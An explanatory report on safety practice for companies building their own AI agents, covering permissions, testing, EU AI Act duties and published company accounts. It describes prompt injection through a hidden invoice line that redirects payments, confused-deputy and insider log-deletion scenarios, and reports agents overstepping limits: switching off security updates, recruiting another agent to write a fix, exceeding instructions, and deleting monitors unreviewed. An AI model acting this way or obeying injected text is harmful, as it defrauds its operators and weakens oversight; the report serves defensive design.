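# Safety practices inside companies that build their own AI agents

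## What an internal AI agent is and what its builder must look after

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps by calling tools, for example to query a database or send an email. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, like the ones behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. An internal agent is one that a company builds or assembles itself and runs for its own staff or on its own systems, for example to sort IT requests or check expense claims. In this report, the builder is that company, not the supplier of the model or platform.

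A builder must test the agent, set its permissions (what it is technically able to read, change or send) and respond when something goes wrong. Companies differ in how well they do this. The maturity of a practice is how far a company has defined it, carries it out and checks it, rather than just writing it into a policy.

### How an agent works

*Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides an agent into four parts: the model, the harness (the instructions and limits the model works under), the tools, and the environment the agent runs in.

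An invented example shows how they fit together. A furniture wholesaler's developers have built an accounts agent around a purchased model. The agent reads the invoices that suppliers email, looks up the matching orders and prepares the payments. One morning a supplier emails an invoice for 60 chairs at £70 each, £4,200 in all.

1. The harness, an ordinary program on the wholesaler's servers, sends the model a long piece of text. It holds the instructions, a description of each tool, and the email with its invoice.
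2. The model writes back a request to use one tool, the order search, with the order number from the invoice.
3. The harness runs the search and adds the result to the text. The wholesaler ordered 50 chairs, not 60.
4. The model reads the longer text and picks the next action. It might search for a second order of ten chairs, draft a question to the supplier, or prepare a payment of £3,500.
5. The loop goes on until the model writes that the task is done or that it needs a person.

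In older automation, a programmer would have written a rule for what to do when quantities disagree. Nobody wrote one for this agent, which makes it useful on messy invoices but also hard to test, because the same invoice can lead to different steps on different days. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other cyber security agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, lists this among the reasons agents are difficult to audit.

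The model only produces text. The harness does everything else, so the builder can block an action there, or in the system behind the tool, regardless of what the model writes. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, how freely it decides what to do towards a goal. An agent that plans freely but can only read order records may be less dangerous than one that follows a strict procedure and can send money.

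### Bought, assembled or written in-house

The wholesaler could have bought its agent. Microsoft sells one for much the same job in Business Central, its business management software. According to Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)*, the agent monitors mailboxes for suppliers' invoices, analyses them and gives a supervisor a draft to review. Microsoft has already done much of the safety work. The agent has its own user account and, according to *Set up Payables Agent (preview)*, a default permission set that restricts it to what processing invoices requires. The customer cannot edit that set directly, but does choose who may give the agent tasks, which mailbox it monitors and which steps it includes. Microsoft keeps the agent's instructions in the code, where users cannot see them, so it does the main testing, though the customer can try the agent on its own invoices and check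 the results. The customer can stop the agent by switching it off, and Microsoft can stop it by withdrawing the service.

An outside supplier's agent is convenient, but IMDA warns that a company may struggle to find out what information the agent relies on, or how it stores and uses data. IMDA advises asking for records of the agent's tool calls before trusting it with anything sensitive.

On a low-code platform, staff assemble an agent from menus, ready-made connections and plain-language instructions. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, for example, offers triggers (such as a new email), logic and links to other companies' services. The wholesaler's finance department could use it to build an accounts agent without a developer. The supplier would run the model and the loop, and the department would write the instructions and choose the connections. Testing then falls to whoever assembled the agent,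 possibly an accountant who has never tested software. That person also sets the initial permissions by choosing what to connect, within any limits set by the company's platform administrators. The same person can switch the agent off, and so can the administrators if they know it exists. Low-code tools also make it easier to create shadow agents, which run in a company without the knowledge or approval of those responsible for security. Aisha Hasan, a product manager in Microsoft's own IT organisation, welcomes the fact that "people with little to no technical background" now have these abilities, in an account that also describes the worry about too many agents with too little oversight.

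The third way is to write the agent in-house and rent only the model, as the wholesaler did. Most builders do not train models. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) found that 17 of the 20 agent projects it covers used closed models from a supplier. The builder can test everything except how the supplier trained the model. It sets every permission and can stop the agent by shutting down its own program. But the supplier may change or retire a version of the model, and the builder must then test again.

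The supplier does less of the safety work here than buyers may assume. Anthropic's *Security model* describes how the work is divided when customers run an agent's sandbox, the closed-off computing space where it works, on their own servers. Anthropic secures the queue of tasks and keeps customers' work separate. The customer has to harden the sandbox and restrict which parts of the network it can reach, and Anthropic does not inspect the result.

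Agents assembled on a platform and agents written in-house both count as internal agents, but an agent bought ready-made does not. IMDA notes that a company that develops and deploys its own agents is both system provider and deployer, which also affects its legal position. Because the wholesaler fills both roles, it has no vendor to ask for test results or a list of known faults, so these exist only if its own developers produced them.

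Nobody has a firm count of how many companies build their own agents. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 47% of organisations combined ready-made agents with components of their own, 21% relied entirely on ready-made agents and 20% built their own. Anthropic, which sells models to builders, and the research firm Material surveyed just over 500 technical leaders in the United States in late 2025. The answers also depend on the options a survey offers. IT Brief UK reported that in a survey by the software company Jitterbit, 55% of American respondents favoured agents coded entirely in-house. Overall, a large share of companies seem to do at least some of the building themselves.

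### The three duties in the accounts agent

Testing means finding out what the agent does before anyone relies on it, and again after each change to the model, the instructions or the tools. The wholesaler's developers might run the agent on 500 old invoices the finance department has already processed and compare the results. Most old invoices are honest, so the developers also need some that a colleague has written to mislead the agent. A red-team exercise goes further, with a planned attack on a company's systems or staff to find weaknesses and test how the company responds.

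Permissions are easily confused with instructions, but they restrict an agent more reliably. An agent told never to alter a supplier's bank details will probably comply, but if its database account has no right to alter them, any attempt fails whatever the model writes. IMDA recommends setting such limits through permissions wherever possible. Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The accounts agent needs to read the invoice mailbox, the orders and the supplier records, and to create draft payments. It doesn't need to read the managing director's email, even if the mail system makes it simpler to grant access to every mailbox.

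The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how this goes wrong in a scenario close to the wholesaler's. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews the permissions only at the start. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and gains all the agent's permissions, so the attacker can change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because the actions come from an agent that the other systems trust.

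An agent's permissions must belong to an account. With a borrowed identity, the agent acts with the account and rights of the employee using it. If a finance clerk starts the accounts agent this way, it can open whatever she can, perhaps including the payroll folder, and the bank's records will show her name against payments she never looked at. With its own identity, the agent has a separate account with its own rights and log entries. The company can then narrow the agent's access and tell its actions from hers, but a junior employee who is not allowed to prepare payments could ask the agent to prepare one, and the agent's account has the right to do it. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem. IMDA's rule of thumb, that an employee should not be able to give an agent more authority than the employee has, deals with part of it.

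An approval point is a step where the agent must wait for a person to agree before continuing. The obvious place for one is just before money leaves the wholesaler's bank account, and IMDA suggests approval points for irreversible actions, including payments. How much protection an approval point gives depends on what the person sees and how much time she has. IMDA proposes tracking how often people reject or change an agent's proposals, since a very low rate may mean they have stopped reading them.

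Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. The accounts agent is badly exposed because its whole job is reading documents from outsiders. An attacker could add a line in tiny white type to an invoice, telling any system that processes it to update the supplier's bank details first. The harness passes both the developers' instructions and the attacker's line to the model as text, and the model has to work out which to obey. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such attacks and monitors for them, but states that its safeguards are "not a guarantee" and urges customers to choose an agent's tools, data and permissions carefully.

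Incident response covers noticing a problem, stopping the agent, repairing the damage and finding the cause. It depends on the audit log, a record of what an agent did, when, with which rights and at whose request. The wholesaler would want to see which invoice led to a payment, what the order search returned and who released the money, so a log that lists only finished payments would not help much.

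### Who may hold a duty

Six parties inside a company might reasonably take on one of these duties, or part of one:

- the team that built the agent, which knows its code and instructions
- the platform team, which runs the servers, accounts and connections that agents use
- the security team, which defends the company's systems and usually handles attacks
- the legal or risk department, which judges what the company may do and whom it must tell after an incident
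- the business unit whose work the agent does, here the finance department
- the employee who uses the agent, here the clerk who releases payments

IMDA gives an example of how to divide the work. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for and limit their access to data. Product teams build, test and monitor them. Security teams define minimum safeguards, run attack tests and respond to incidents. Users report faults. This division is sensible, but it splits responsibility for permissions among the first three groups, and none of them is clearly responsible for checking that an agent's current access still matches what the leaders agreed to.

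The framework also describes how PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent system that drafts sections of internal reports. A use case owner is accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls and access rights, an internal AI team builds and maintains the system, and the staff who use it check every draft. The list does not include incident response, perhaps because the firm's wider rules cover it. That omission may not matter much for a drafting tool whose output people read before using, but it would matter for an agent that prepares payments.

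Suppose the invoice with the hidden line arrives at the wholesaler. It is for £38,000 and matches a real order. The agent changes the bank details in the supplier's record and prepares the payment, and the clerk releases it along with forty others. Her screen shows the correct supplier name and amount but doesn't show the account number.

The developers had tested the agent on old invoices and expected the security team to try hostile ones. The security team thought the agent was a feature of the finance software, which it had already reviewed. The platform team had given the agent the right to change supplier records because the developers had requested it with the finance manager's approval. The finance manager had approved "access to supplier records" without knowing that this included changing bank details. The clerk assumed that somebody had built a check for that.

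The supplier calls on a Friday evening to ask why the payment has not arrived. The clerk cannot stop the agent. An engineer on the platform team can disable its account, but does not know what else depends on it and would rather wait for the developers, who have nobody on call at weekends. Nobody contacts the legal department until Monday, when the bank has little chance of recovering the money.

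The wholesaler had people who could have done each job, but it had not decided who would. No one was especially careless. The usual remedy is to name an owner, a person or team inside the company who is accountable for one agent. If the finance manager had been the owner, the clerk would at least have known whom to call on Friday. But a finance manager who could not disable the agent's account and had never seen its test results would still have needed to reach the engineer and the developers.

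## What official guidance and law ask of a company that builds its own agents

Companies that build their own AI agents can find a lot of official advice but not much law. The most detailed advice comes from six cyber security agencies, and following it is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its heavier duties cover only certain uses of AI and start to apply in December 2027.

### The six agencies' guidance

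The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), describes it as the Five Eyes' first cyber security guidance specifically about AI agents. The Five Eyes is the intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. The guidance is written for government bodies, industry and operators of critical infrastructure. It carries no penalties and sets up no inspections, so only surveys indicate how many companies follow it. An insurer or a court might still judge a company against it after something goes wrong.

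The agencies sort the risks into five groups:

- Privilege risks arise when an agent can do more than its task requires, or when somebody steals the keys it uses to identify itself. One of the agencies' examples is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, not just those of the person asking.
- Design and configuration risks come from the way the builder sets the system up. If the system checks an agent's rights only at start-up, an attacker can go on using a permission that should have lapsed.
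- Behaviour risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates, because updates require a restart.
- Structural risks come from connecting agents to each other and to outside tools. If one agent invents a fact and the next accepts it, the error spreads.
- Accountability risks arise when nobody can work out afterwards which component or design choice caused a result. Several agents may each have made part of the decision and left part of the record.

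The groups overlap a good deal. The agencies list their example of a purchasing agent with broad access under privilege, but the scenario also includes a structural fault, because other agents had come to rely on the purchasing agent's output and trusted whatever it did. It also includes an accountability fault, because the attacker acts through a trusted agent's identity and even a complete audit log can therefore look legitimate and delay detection.

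In another scenario, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider does not belong to the IT group that may delete logs. Better instructions might have helped, but it would be more reliable to check the requester's own permissions and deny the agent write access to logs, as the agencies recommend elsewhere in the document.

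### Starting with low-risk tasks

The agencies' central advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They also suggest asking whether the company needs an agent at all, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it. They say that until standards and testing methods mature, companies should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

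Taken literally, this would probably rule out the accounts agent, which handles money. It also seems inconsistent with the agencies' detailed advice on approving high-impact actions, which a strictly low-risk agent would never take. The agencies also recommend classifying each of an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and how easily it could be reversed, which is more workable. For the wholesaler, looking up an order carries little risk. Drafting a payment carries more, but the clerk can still delete the draft. A change to a supplier's bank details could send every later payment to a thief, and the company may not get the money back. The wholesaler could let the agent do the first two jobs and leave bank details to a person.

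The agencies recommend giving an agent more access and independence in stages, only as evaluations justify it, and with a way to undo the change if the agent fails. They also want controls that stop an agent approved for low-risk work from moving into riskier work by itself. The agencies leave it to the company to decide when the evidence is good enough for the next stage.

### The recommendations under the three duties

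The agencies recommend testing an agent in a sandbox before it touches live systems, and designing the tests around the attacks the company expects. Testers should vary the conditions, including which tools the agent can reach, how much it may do on its own and whether other agents are present. Red-team exercises should look for loopholes and unintended behaviour, and testing should continue after launch. The agencies also want companies to check regularly whether an agent can get round its safeguards, including human approval steps. Some of the advice is about training models, so a company that rents its model cannot follow it.

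The agencies warn that existing methods for evaluating agents' security may give different results after small changes in wording and only partly capture real working conditions. In their view, these gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A builder that has done all the recommended testing therefore still needs tight permissions, because the agent could do something the tests missed.

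Permissions get the most specific advice:

- Each agent should have its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys.
- The company should keep a register of approved agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key that is not on it.
- The system should check an agent's rights at every request, and powerful actions should need credentials issued for the occasion.
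- Agents should use only approved tools and should not be able to change their own privileges.
- A person should approve high-impact actions beforehand. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions those are, not the agent.

Checking every request would not have protected the wholesaler, because its agent had a valid right to change supplier records and the change to the bank details would have passed. The company needed to withhold that right or require approval before the agent could use it. The register can stop an unknown agent that presents its own key, but an agent that presents an employee's credentials may look like the employee.

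The agencies also suggest having several agents approve moderately important actions, and adding a person when the stakes are high. This may catch random mistakes, but it seems less likely to stop prompt injection. Two agents built on the same model could both follow the same instruction hidden in an invoice, and the agencies warn that one compromised agent can mislead others.

For the technical side, they point to existing security frameworks, including the "zero trust" guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under zero trust, a system verifies every request, even one from a user or program already inside the company's network. The NIST guidance is voluntary for private companies and predates today's agents, but the principle would have helped in the purchasing scenario.

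The agencies recommend writing and testing incident response procedures to detect, contain and recover from an attack on an agent. The builder should be able to restore an earlier version of the agent that is known to behave well. If an agent starts acting oddly, the system should cut its permissions automatically. A person should have to approve any request to delete logs. Logs should record the tools the agent used, the information it retrieved and any changes to its privileges. The agencies admit that such logs can become so long and repetitive that investigators struggle to find anything in them.

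In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate followed up with advice that again included live monitoring and a way to interrupt or halt agents. Having a way to halt the agent was not enough to prevent the wholesaler's problems that Friday evening, because the engineer hesitated to use it.

### Whom the agencies hold accountable

The agencies address their advice on design mainly to "developers", and their advice on deployment and operation mainly to "vendors" and "operators". A company that builds its own agent is both developer and operator, so nearly all of the advice applies to it, while a company that buys one can leave much of the design advice to its supplier.

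The labels help much less inside the company. The agencies recommend that policies define legal accountability and "risk ownership" for agents, and that companies clearly assign responsibility for errors and harm. They do not say whether the owner should be a director, the head of security or the manager whose department uses the agent. This is reasonable, because a bank and a forty-person wholesaler cannot organise themselves in the same way. But at the wholesaler, the finance, platform and security teams could each have read the guidance and concluded that one of the others was the operator.

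Singapore's framework is also voluntary. It goes further by dividing the work among groups of staff, but a company still has to name the people in each group and decide who acts when two groups disagree.

### Provider and deployer under the EU AI Act

The AI Act assigns companies duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service "under its own name or trademark". It defines a deployer as a company that uses an AI system under its authority in the course of its work. Providers of high-risk systems have much heavier duties than deployers.

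The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use. A company that builds an agent and starts using it is the deployer, and can therefore also be the provider, even though nobody sells the agent.

The Act expressly includes own use, so any argument that a builder's agent carries no "name or trademark" looks weak, although those words fit a product on sale better than a program on a company's own server. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary, lists creating an agent to sift CVs among the ways an organisation can take on a provider's duties.

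Those duties matter mainly for high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Paying suppliers' invoices is not among them, so the high-risk duties would not apply to the accounts agent, even though it could lose the company a great deal of money. The Act mainly aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and payment fraud against a furniture wholesaler poses relatively little threat to these.

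One general duty would still apply if the wholesaler used the accounts agent in the EU. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced a stricter obligation to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, so companies no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

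### An agent that screens job applicants

Suppose the wholesaler opens a warehouse in Rotterdam and receives 600 applications for 20 jobs. Its HR department builds an agent on a rented model. The agent reads each CV, compares it with the job description and scores the applicant out of 100. It passes the 40 CVs with the highest scores to the HR manager, who reads them and decides whom to interview.

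This agent would very probably be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe a very similar tool that ranks candidates for recruiters, who remain free to overrule it. The Commission classes it as high-risk because the rankings are a primary input to the decision. The May 2026 draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority.

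The HR manager's review does not change the result. In the Commission's reading, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and a human check does not alter that purpose. This seems right here, because the manager never sees the 560 people the agent left out. The wholesaler also could not avoid the rules by using one agent to extract qualifications, another to score them and a third to write the shortlist, since the Commission would assess the linked agents as a whole.

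An exemption covers systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already completed, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare for an assessment. An agent that converts CVs into a common format, or sorts degrees into standard categories without judging them, could qualify. Its builder would have to document why it qualifies and register it in an EU database. A system that profiles people can never use the exemption.

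Adding a single sentence to an agent's instructions can move it from one case to the other. Someone in human resources might start with an agent that tidies CVs and later add "and tell me which ten look strongest". That would turn a preparatory tool into one that evaluates candidates, without a programmer's involvement. Anyone who can edit the instructions can therefore change the company's legal duties, and the legal department may not hear about it.

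As provider of the screening agent, the wholesaler would have to manage that system's risks and write detailed technical documentation before using it. It would also have to assess whether the agent meets the Act's requirements, declare that it does, attach the CE mark (the EU's sign of conformity) and register it. Data Protection Report warns that compiling the documentation after development will be harder than compiling it during development.

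The wholesaler would probably make the assessment itself, because outside bodies currently assess only biometric systems among the uses listed in Annex III of the European Union's AI Act. The company that built the screening agent would therefore also decide whether its tests were good enough, subject to later supervision by the authorities. The Act's requirements cover bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy and vulnerability to attack, so testing the agent on last year's successful applicants would not be enough, particularly if the recruiters had favoured men.

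The provider's duties continue after launch. The law firm Pinsent Masons includes monitoring, record-keeping and incident reporting among the obligations of the high-risk regime. Serious incidents include malfunctions that lead to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, so an agent that unlawfully marked down women's applications could cause one. An incident plan written only by the security team might miss this because it wouldn't look like an attack.

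As the deployer, the wholesaler would also have to tell applicants that it uses AI and assign competent people to oversee the agent. The HR manager might be a suitable overseer if she understood how the scoring worked and had time to look at some of the rejected applications.

If the wholesaler bought a screening product, it would normally be only a deployer, and most of the heavier work would fall to the supplier. It could still become a provider by putting its own name on the product, modifying it substantially or using a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Data Protection Report says a company can do the last of these by using a general-purpose AI tool to assess candidates, and advises companies to prevent such accidents with policies and, ideally, technical controls. Low-code platforms make these accidents more likely, since one recruiter could quickly make the company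 a provider without meaning to.

### The dates now in force

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which entered into force on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of certain regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU's legislators said they postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. In May 2026, three of the planned standards, on risk management, cyber security and quality management, were available as drafts, and most of the others were still in preparation.

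The high-risk duties will apply to an agent that the wholesaler puts into service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. This gives builders some reason to launch early. But agents rarely stay the same for long, and a builder would have to judge whether a new model or an extra tool counts as a significant change. A supplier that retires an old model could force the builder to make that judgment at an awkward time.

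During the postponement, EU data protection law still applies to the personal data that recruitment agents process, and the National Law Review cautions companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause in AI regulation. But for now, a company that builds a new screening agent can run it without the conformity assessment that the Act will eventually require.

### Who has to act inside the company

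The AI Act's definitions determine which company is responsible for an agent, but not which department within it. If the wholesaler's screening agent discriminates, the wholesaler cannot blame an outside provider, but its human resources department, developers and legal department can still blame each other. The Commission plans further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers. These may help with the paperwork, but the wholesaler will still have to decide who on its staff is responsible for the agent.

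The EU goes into more detail for the companies that make the most capable models. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a code for general-purpose AI under which these companies define and allocate responsibility for risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code deals with large-scale risks from the models themselves and does not cover a wholesaler that rents a model.

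The wholesaler could borrow the European scheme anyway. Its board could oversee the risks, the finance manager take responsibility for the accounts agent's risks, the security team monitor the agent, and an outside auditor check the arrangement once a year. This would be clearly better than having nobody in charge. The finance manager would have a reason to ask what "access to supplier records" included, and the auditor might notice that nobody had tested the agent with a hostile invoice. But even with all four roles filled, the engineer might not know whether he may disable the agent's account on a Friday evening.

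## How companies say they set permissions and prepare for incidents

Several companies have published accounts of the agents they built for their own staff. They explain permissions in some detail, and their designs are similar. An agent can usually read much more than it can change, and a person reviews its code before it goes live. The companies write much less about what they would do if an agent caused harm, so most of the advice on that comes from other sources.

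### Anthropic's four questions

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, has written a guide for people who run security at other companies. Clinton (2026), in *Zero risk isn't the job*, lists four questions that Anthropic asks about a proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in? This means anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter, such as outside email or a public web page.
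2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. How much damage could it do if it went wrong? Clinton multiplies how far the damage would spread by how severe it would be.
4. What can the security team see, and can it tell the agent's actions from a user's?

Clinton's rule for acting on the answers is a version of least privilege. Anthropic usually turns an agent on for a small group, watches what the agent does, and then widens access.

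His main example is an agent that helps when something goes wrong with Anthropic's live systems. An engineer paged at 2 a.m. used to have to open a chat channel, bring in the right colleagues and document everything while working on the problem. Anthropic gave much of that work to the agent, which has three tools. It can read the live systems' logs, which contain no personal data. It can also open the channel and run the process in Slack, a workplace chat program, and draft a document for the review afterwards.

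The answers to the four questions were reassuring. The agent read only Anthropic's own logs and internal messages, so the reviewers judged that none of its input was untrusted. It could create documents and messages but could not edit or delete anything, change permissions or contact outside systems. The worst outcome the reviewers could think of was mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted chat channel. The security team's central log system recorded every action, and the reviewers expected anything odd to surface there within minutes.

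The answer about untrusted content may be slightly too favorable. Logs often record text that outsiders typed, such as search terms or file names, so an attacker might be able to plant an instruction in a log without breaking in. Removing personal data from the logs would not prevent this.

In November 2025 Anthropic moved the agent from the model Claude Opus 4 to the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident soon afterwards, the agent found the cause before the engineer arrived. It had no access to the code, so it messaged another agent that did on Slack and asked for a fix. The other agent wrote one, and a person reviewed it before it went live. Anthropic's staff later pieced this together from the logs. Clinton concludes that companies should limit what an agent can reach rather than rely on what they believe today's model can't do. He also concludes that the controls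 worked, since a person still had to review the change.

That seems right, but the original estimate of the damage overlooked what permission to post in Slack allowed. Posting looked harmless when only people read the messages, but once another agent was reading them too, anyone who could post could ask that agent to do anything it was able to do. The review that kept the code out of the live systems restricted the second agent, and the outcome could have been worse if Anthropic had been less careful with that agent.

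### Agents at OpenAI, Stripe, Ramp and Spotify

*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about the company's data. It can query a platform of 70,000 datasets, through OpenAI's own data warehouse, and search internal messages and documents. Employees use it through Slack, a web page or their programming tools. The agent has the same access rights as the employee asking, so she can only query tables that she could already open. If she lacks access, the agent tells her or uses data she is allowed to see. Nobody has to approve a query, but the employee can see a summary of the steps and check the raw results. VentureBeat reports that over 4,000 of OpenAI's 5,000 employees use the company's data tools.

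The agent borrows the access rights of the employee using it, so she can't use it to read what she shouldn't. This protects less against outside attackers, because the agent can also search the web. An attacker could hide instructions in a web page to try to misuse everything a senior employee is allowed to read, a risk Xu and colleagues do not discuss. Employees can also save corrections to a memory that all users share, so one mistaken correction could spoil many later answers.

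Stripe, a payments company, has coding agents that work without supervision. According to Stripe's *Minions*, an engineer typically starts one with a Slack message and gets back a proposed code change. If she is happy with it, she submits it for a colleague to review. Stripe merges more than 1,300 such changes a week. The agents never stop to ask permission while they work because, according to the second part of *Minions*, each runs on a disposable cloud machine with no access to real user data or live services and only restricted internet access. A mistake should therefore affect only that machine.

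The agent can reach beyond its machine by calling tools on a central Stripe server, which holds nearly 500 of them, some connected to outside services. Stripe gives the agent a small selection by default, which engineers can extend, and has a separate control framework to prevent destructive actions. Stripe doesn't explain how the framework identifies a destructive action or whose account the tools use. These details matter because the central server is the main way for a mistake to affect systems outside the machine.

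Ramp, a financial software company, uses an internal coding agent called Inspect. According to InfoQ (2026), Inspect runs code in sandboxes supplied by Modal and lets colleagues watch and guide its work together. Ramp also uses it to maintain a spreadsheet product. One agent reads each new piece of code and creates monitors, or automatic alarms for faults. When a monitor goes off, another agent reproduces the fault in a sandbox and proposes a fix, which an engineer must review before it goes live. Inspect posts in Slack under its own name, but Ramp does not say whose permissions it uses elsewhere.

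The system caught 40 real bugs in its first week, but most of the alarms were false. Ramp therefore let the agent adjust or delete monitors it classified as noise, and mentions no human review of those deletions. This may be riskier than letting the agent propose code, because an engineer has to approve a proposed fix, while people may not notice a missing alarm until the fault it should have caught reaches customers. Ramp advises companies to keep some human-written monitoring in case something goes seriously wrong.

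Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a more tightly restricted coding agent, which can see the relevant code, edit files and run automatic checks. It works in a sandbox with almost no access to other systems, and separate software submits the code and handles communication with users. A second language model compares each change with the original request and rejects about a quarter of the agent's sessions, most often because the agent went beyond its instructions. After about half of these rejections, the agent corrects itself. Spotify had not yet tested the second model's accuracy, so it may have rejected some good changes and passed some bad ones.

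In June 2026 Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* announced shared sessions, in which several developers can work with one agent. Sharing a session makes it harder to record who asked the agent to do something. The write-ups from Stripe, Ramp and Spotify explain who checks a code change, but not who owns the agent.

### Setting permissions for the accounts agent

The furniture wholesaler could apply much of this to its accounts agent, but its problem is harder than Anthropic's was because almost everything the agent reads comes from outsiders.

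The developers should first list every action the agent needs, including small ones such as drafting a question to a supplier. The finance manager should approve that list, not a broad phrase such as "access to supplier records". The developers should also list whatever reads the agent's output. If another program automatically pays any invoice marked "checked", an agent that can mark an invoice can trigger its payment.

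Companies also have to choose whether an agent acts under its own identity or a person's. An agent with its own identity can become a confused deputy, meaning that people can use it to do things they lack permission to do themselves. When an agent uses a person's identity, it is harder to tell from the log which of them acted. The payments company Block adds in *Who's Asking?* that other systems then can't apply stricter rules to the agent than to that person.

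Block therefore sends both identities with a request. The agent gets only the rights that appear in both of two sets:

effective rights = rights the user holds now ∩ rights the user has agreed to delegate

Suppose the clerk can search orders, draft payments and release payments. She has agreed that the agent may search orders, draft payments and read contracts, but she lost her own access to contracts last month. The agent can search orders and draft payments. It can't release payments, because she never delegated that right, or read contracts, because she no longer has that right herself. The system that receives the agent's request can still refuse it under its own rules.

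Setting permissions gets more complicated when agents pass work to each other. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes an engineer at Uber who asks an agent about an alarm. That agent calls a second one to investigate, and the second calls a third to change the alarm's settings. The proposed change would carry only the third agent's name, so nobody could trace it back to the engineer. Uber now issues a new digital token each time one agent calls another. The token names everyone in the chain, works for only one destination and expires within minutes. Before issuing it, Uber checks a register to confirm that the agent belongs on the machine it is running on. Thousands of Uber's agents use the system, though the company is still moving some older ones over.

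Clinton would rather avoid agents that carry a person's access rights into systems that person isn't watching, because he thinks responsibility becomes ambiguous there. Anthropic's agents either have their own single-purpose account or use the credentials of an employee who is at the keyboard and answers for the result. Block and Uber have built systems for the case Clinton would avoid. Their tokens identify who started the work, but they can't show whether that engineer would have wanted what the third agent in a chain did.

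The accounts agent mostly works from a mailbox with nobody present, so it should have its own identity. The wholesaler will have to create, review and eventually close that account. When the clerk asks the agent for something, the finance system should check her rights as well as the agent's. A company of this size probably can't build what Uber built, but its developers could at least have the harness pass on the clerk's verified user name.

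The developers should then set read and write permissions separately for each action. Clinton suggests letting an agent draft an email but not send it, and removing the delete function if the company fears deletion most. The accounts agent could be allowed to draft a payment but not to edit a supplier's record. Reading also needs limits, because an agent that can read the payroll and send email could leak everyone's salary without changing any records.

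The wholesaler should also limit how much of each system the agent can use, and for how long. The agent may not need bank details, because it could put a supplier's reference number on the draft and the finance system could fill in the account number. The platform team could cap each draft at, say, £10,000 and send anything larger to the finance manager. It could also replace the agent's permanent password with short-lived tokens, as Uber does. The finance manager should review the permissions whenever the developers change the model, since Anthropic's agent behaved differently after an upgrade even though its tools and permissions had stayed the same.

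The platform team should enforce all these limits outside the model. Spotify's agent cannot submit code even if someone persuades it to try, because another program does that job. In the remote version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the sandbox never holds the keys to other systems. A separate program adds them to each outgoing request, so an attacker who takes over the agent cannot steal them. The sandbox can contact only addresses on an approved list. Clinton calls this the strongest control against prompt injection, because it stops the sandbox from sending stolen data to an attacker. The list would help the wholesaler less against invoice fraud, where the attacker wants a payment and the agent only has to write to the company's own finance system.

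Finally, the harness and the finance system should log every action. For each tool call, Claude Cowork can send the customer's security team the tool's name, the details of the request, the user, how long the call took and whether it succeeded. The wholesaler would also want the log to show the values before and after any change. The log should go to the security team and be kept where the agent can't reach it. Clinton notes that Cowork's stream includes what users typed, so a company may need to consult its privacy staff before turning the stream on.

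### What to do when the agent goes wrong

Incident response for AI agents is new. *AIR* (2026) introduced what it called the first incident response framework for language model agents, which builds detection, containment and recovery into the agent's own loop. This could save time, but a company would still need a way to stop the agent from outside in case the loop itself causes the incident.

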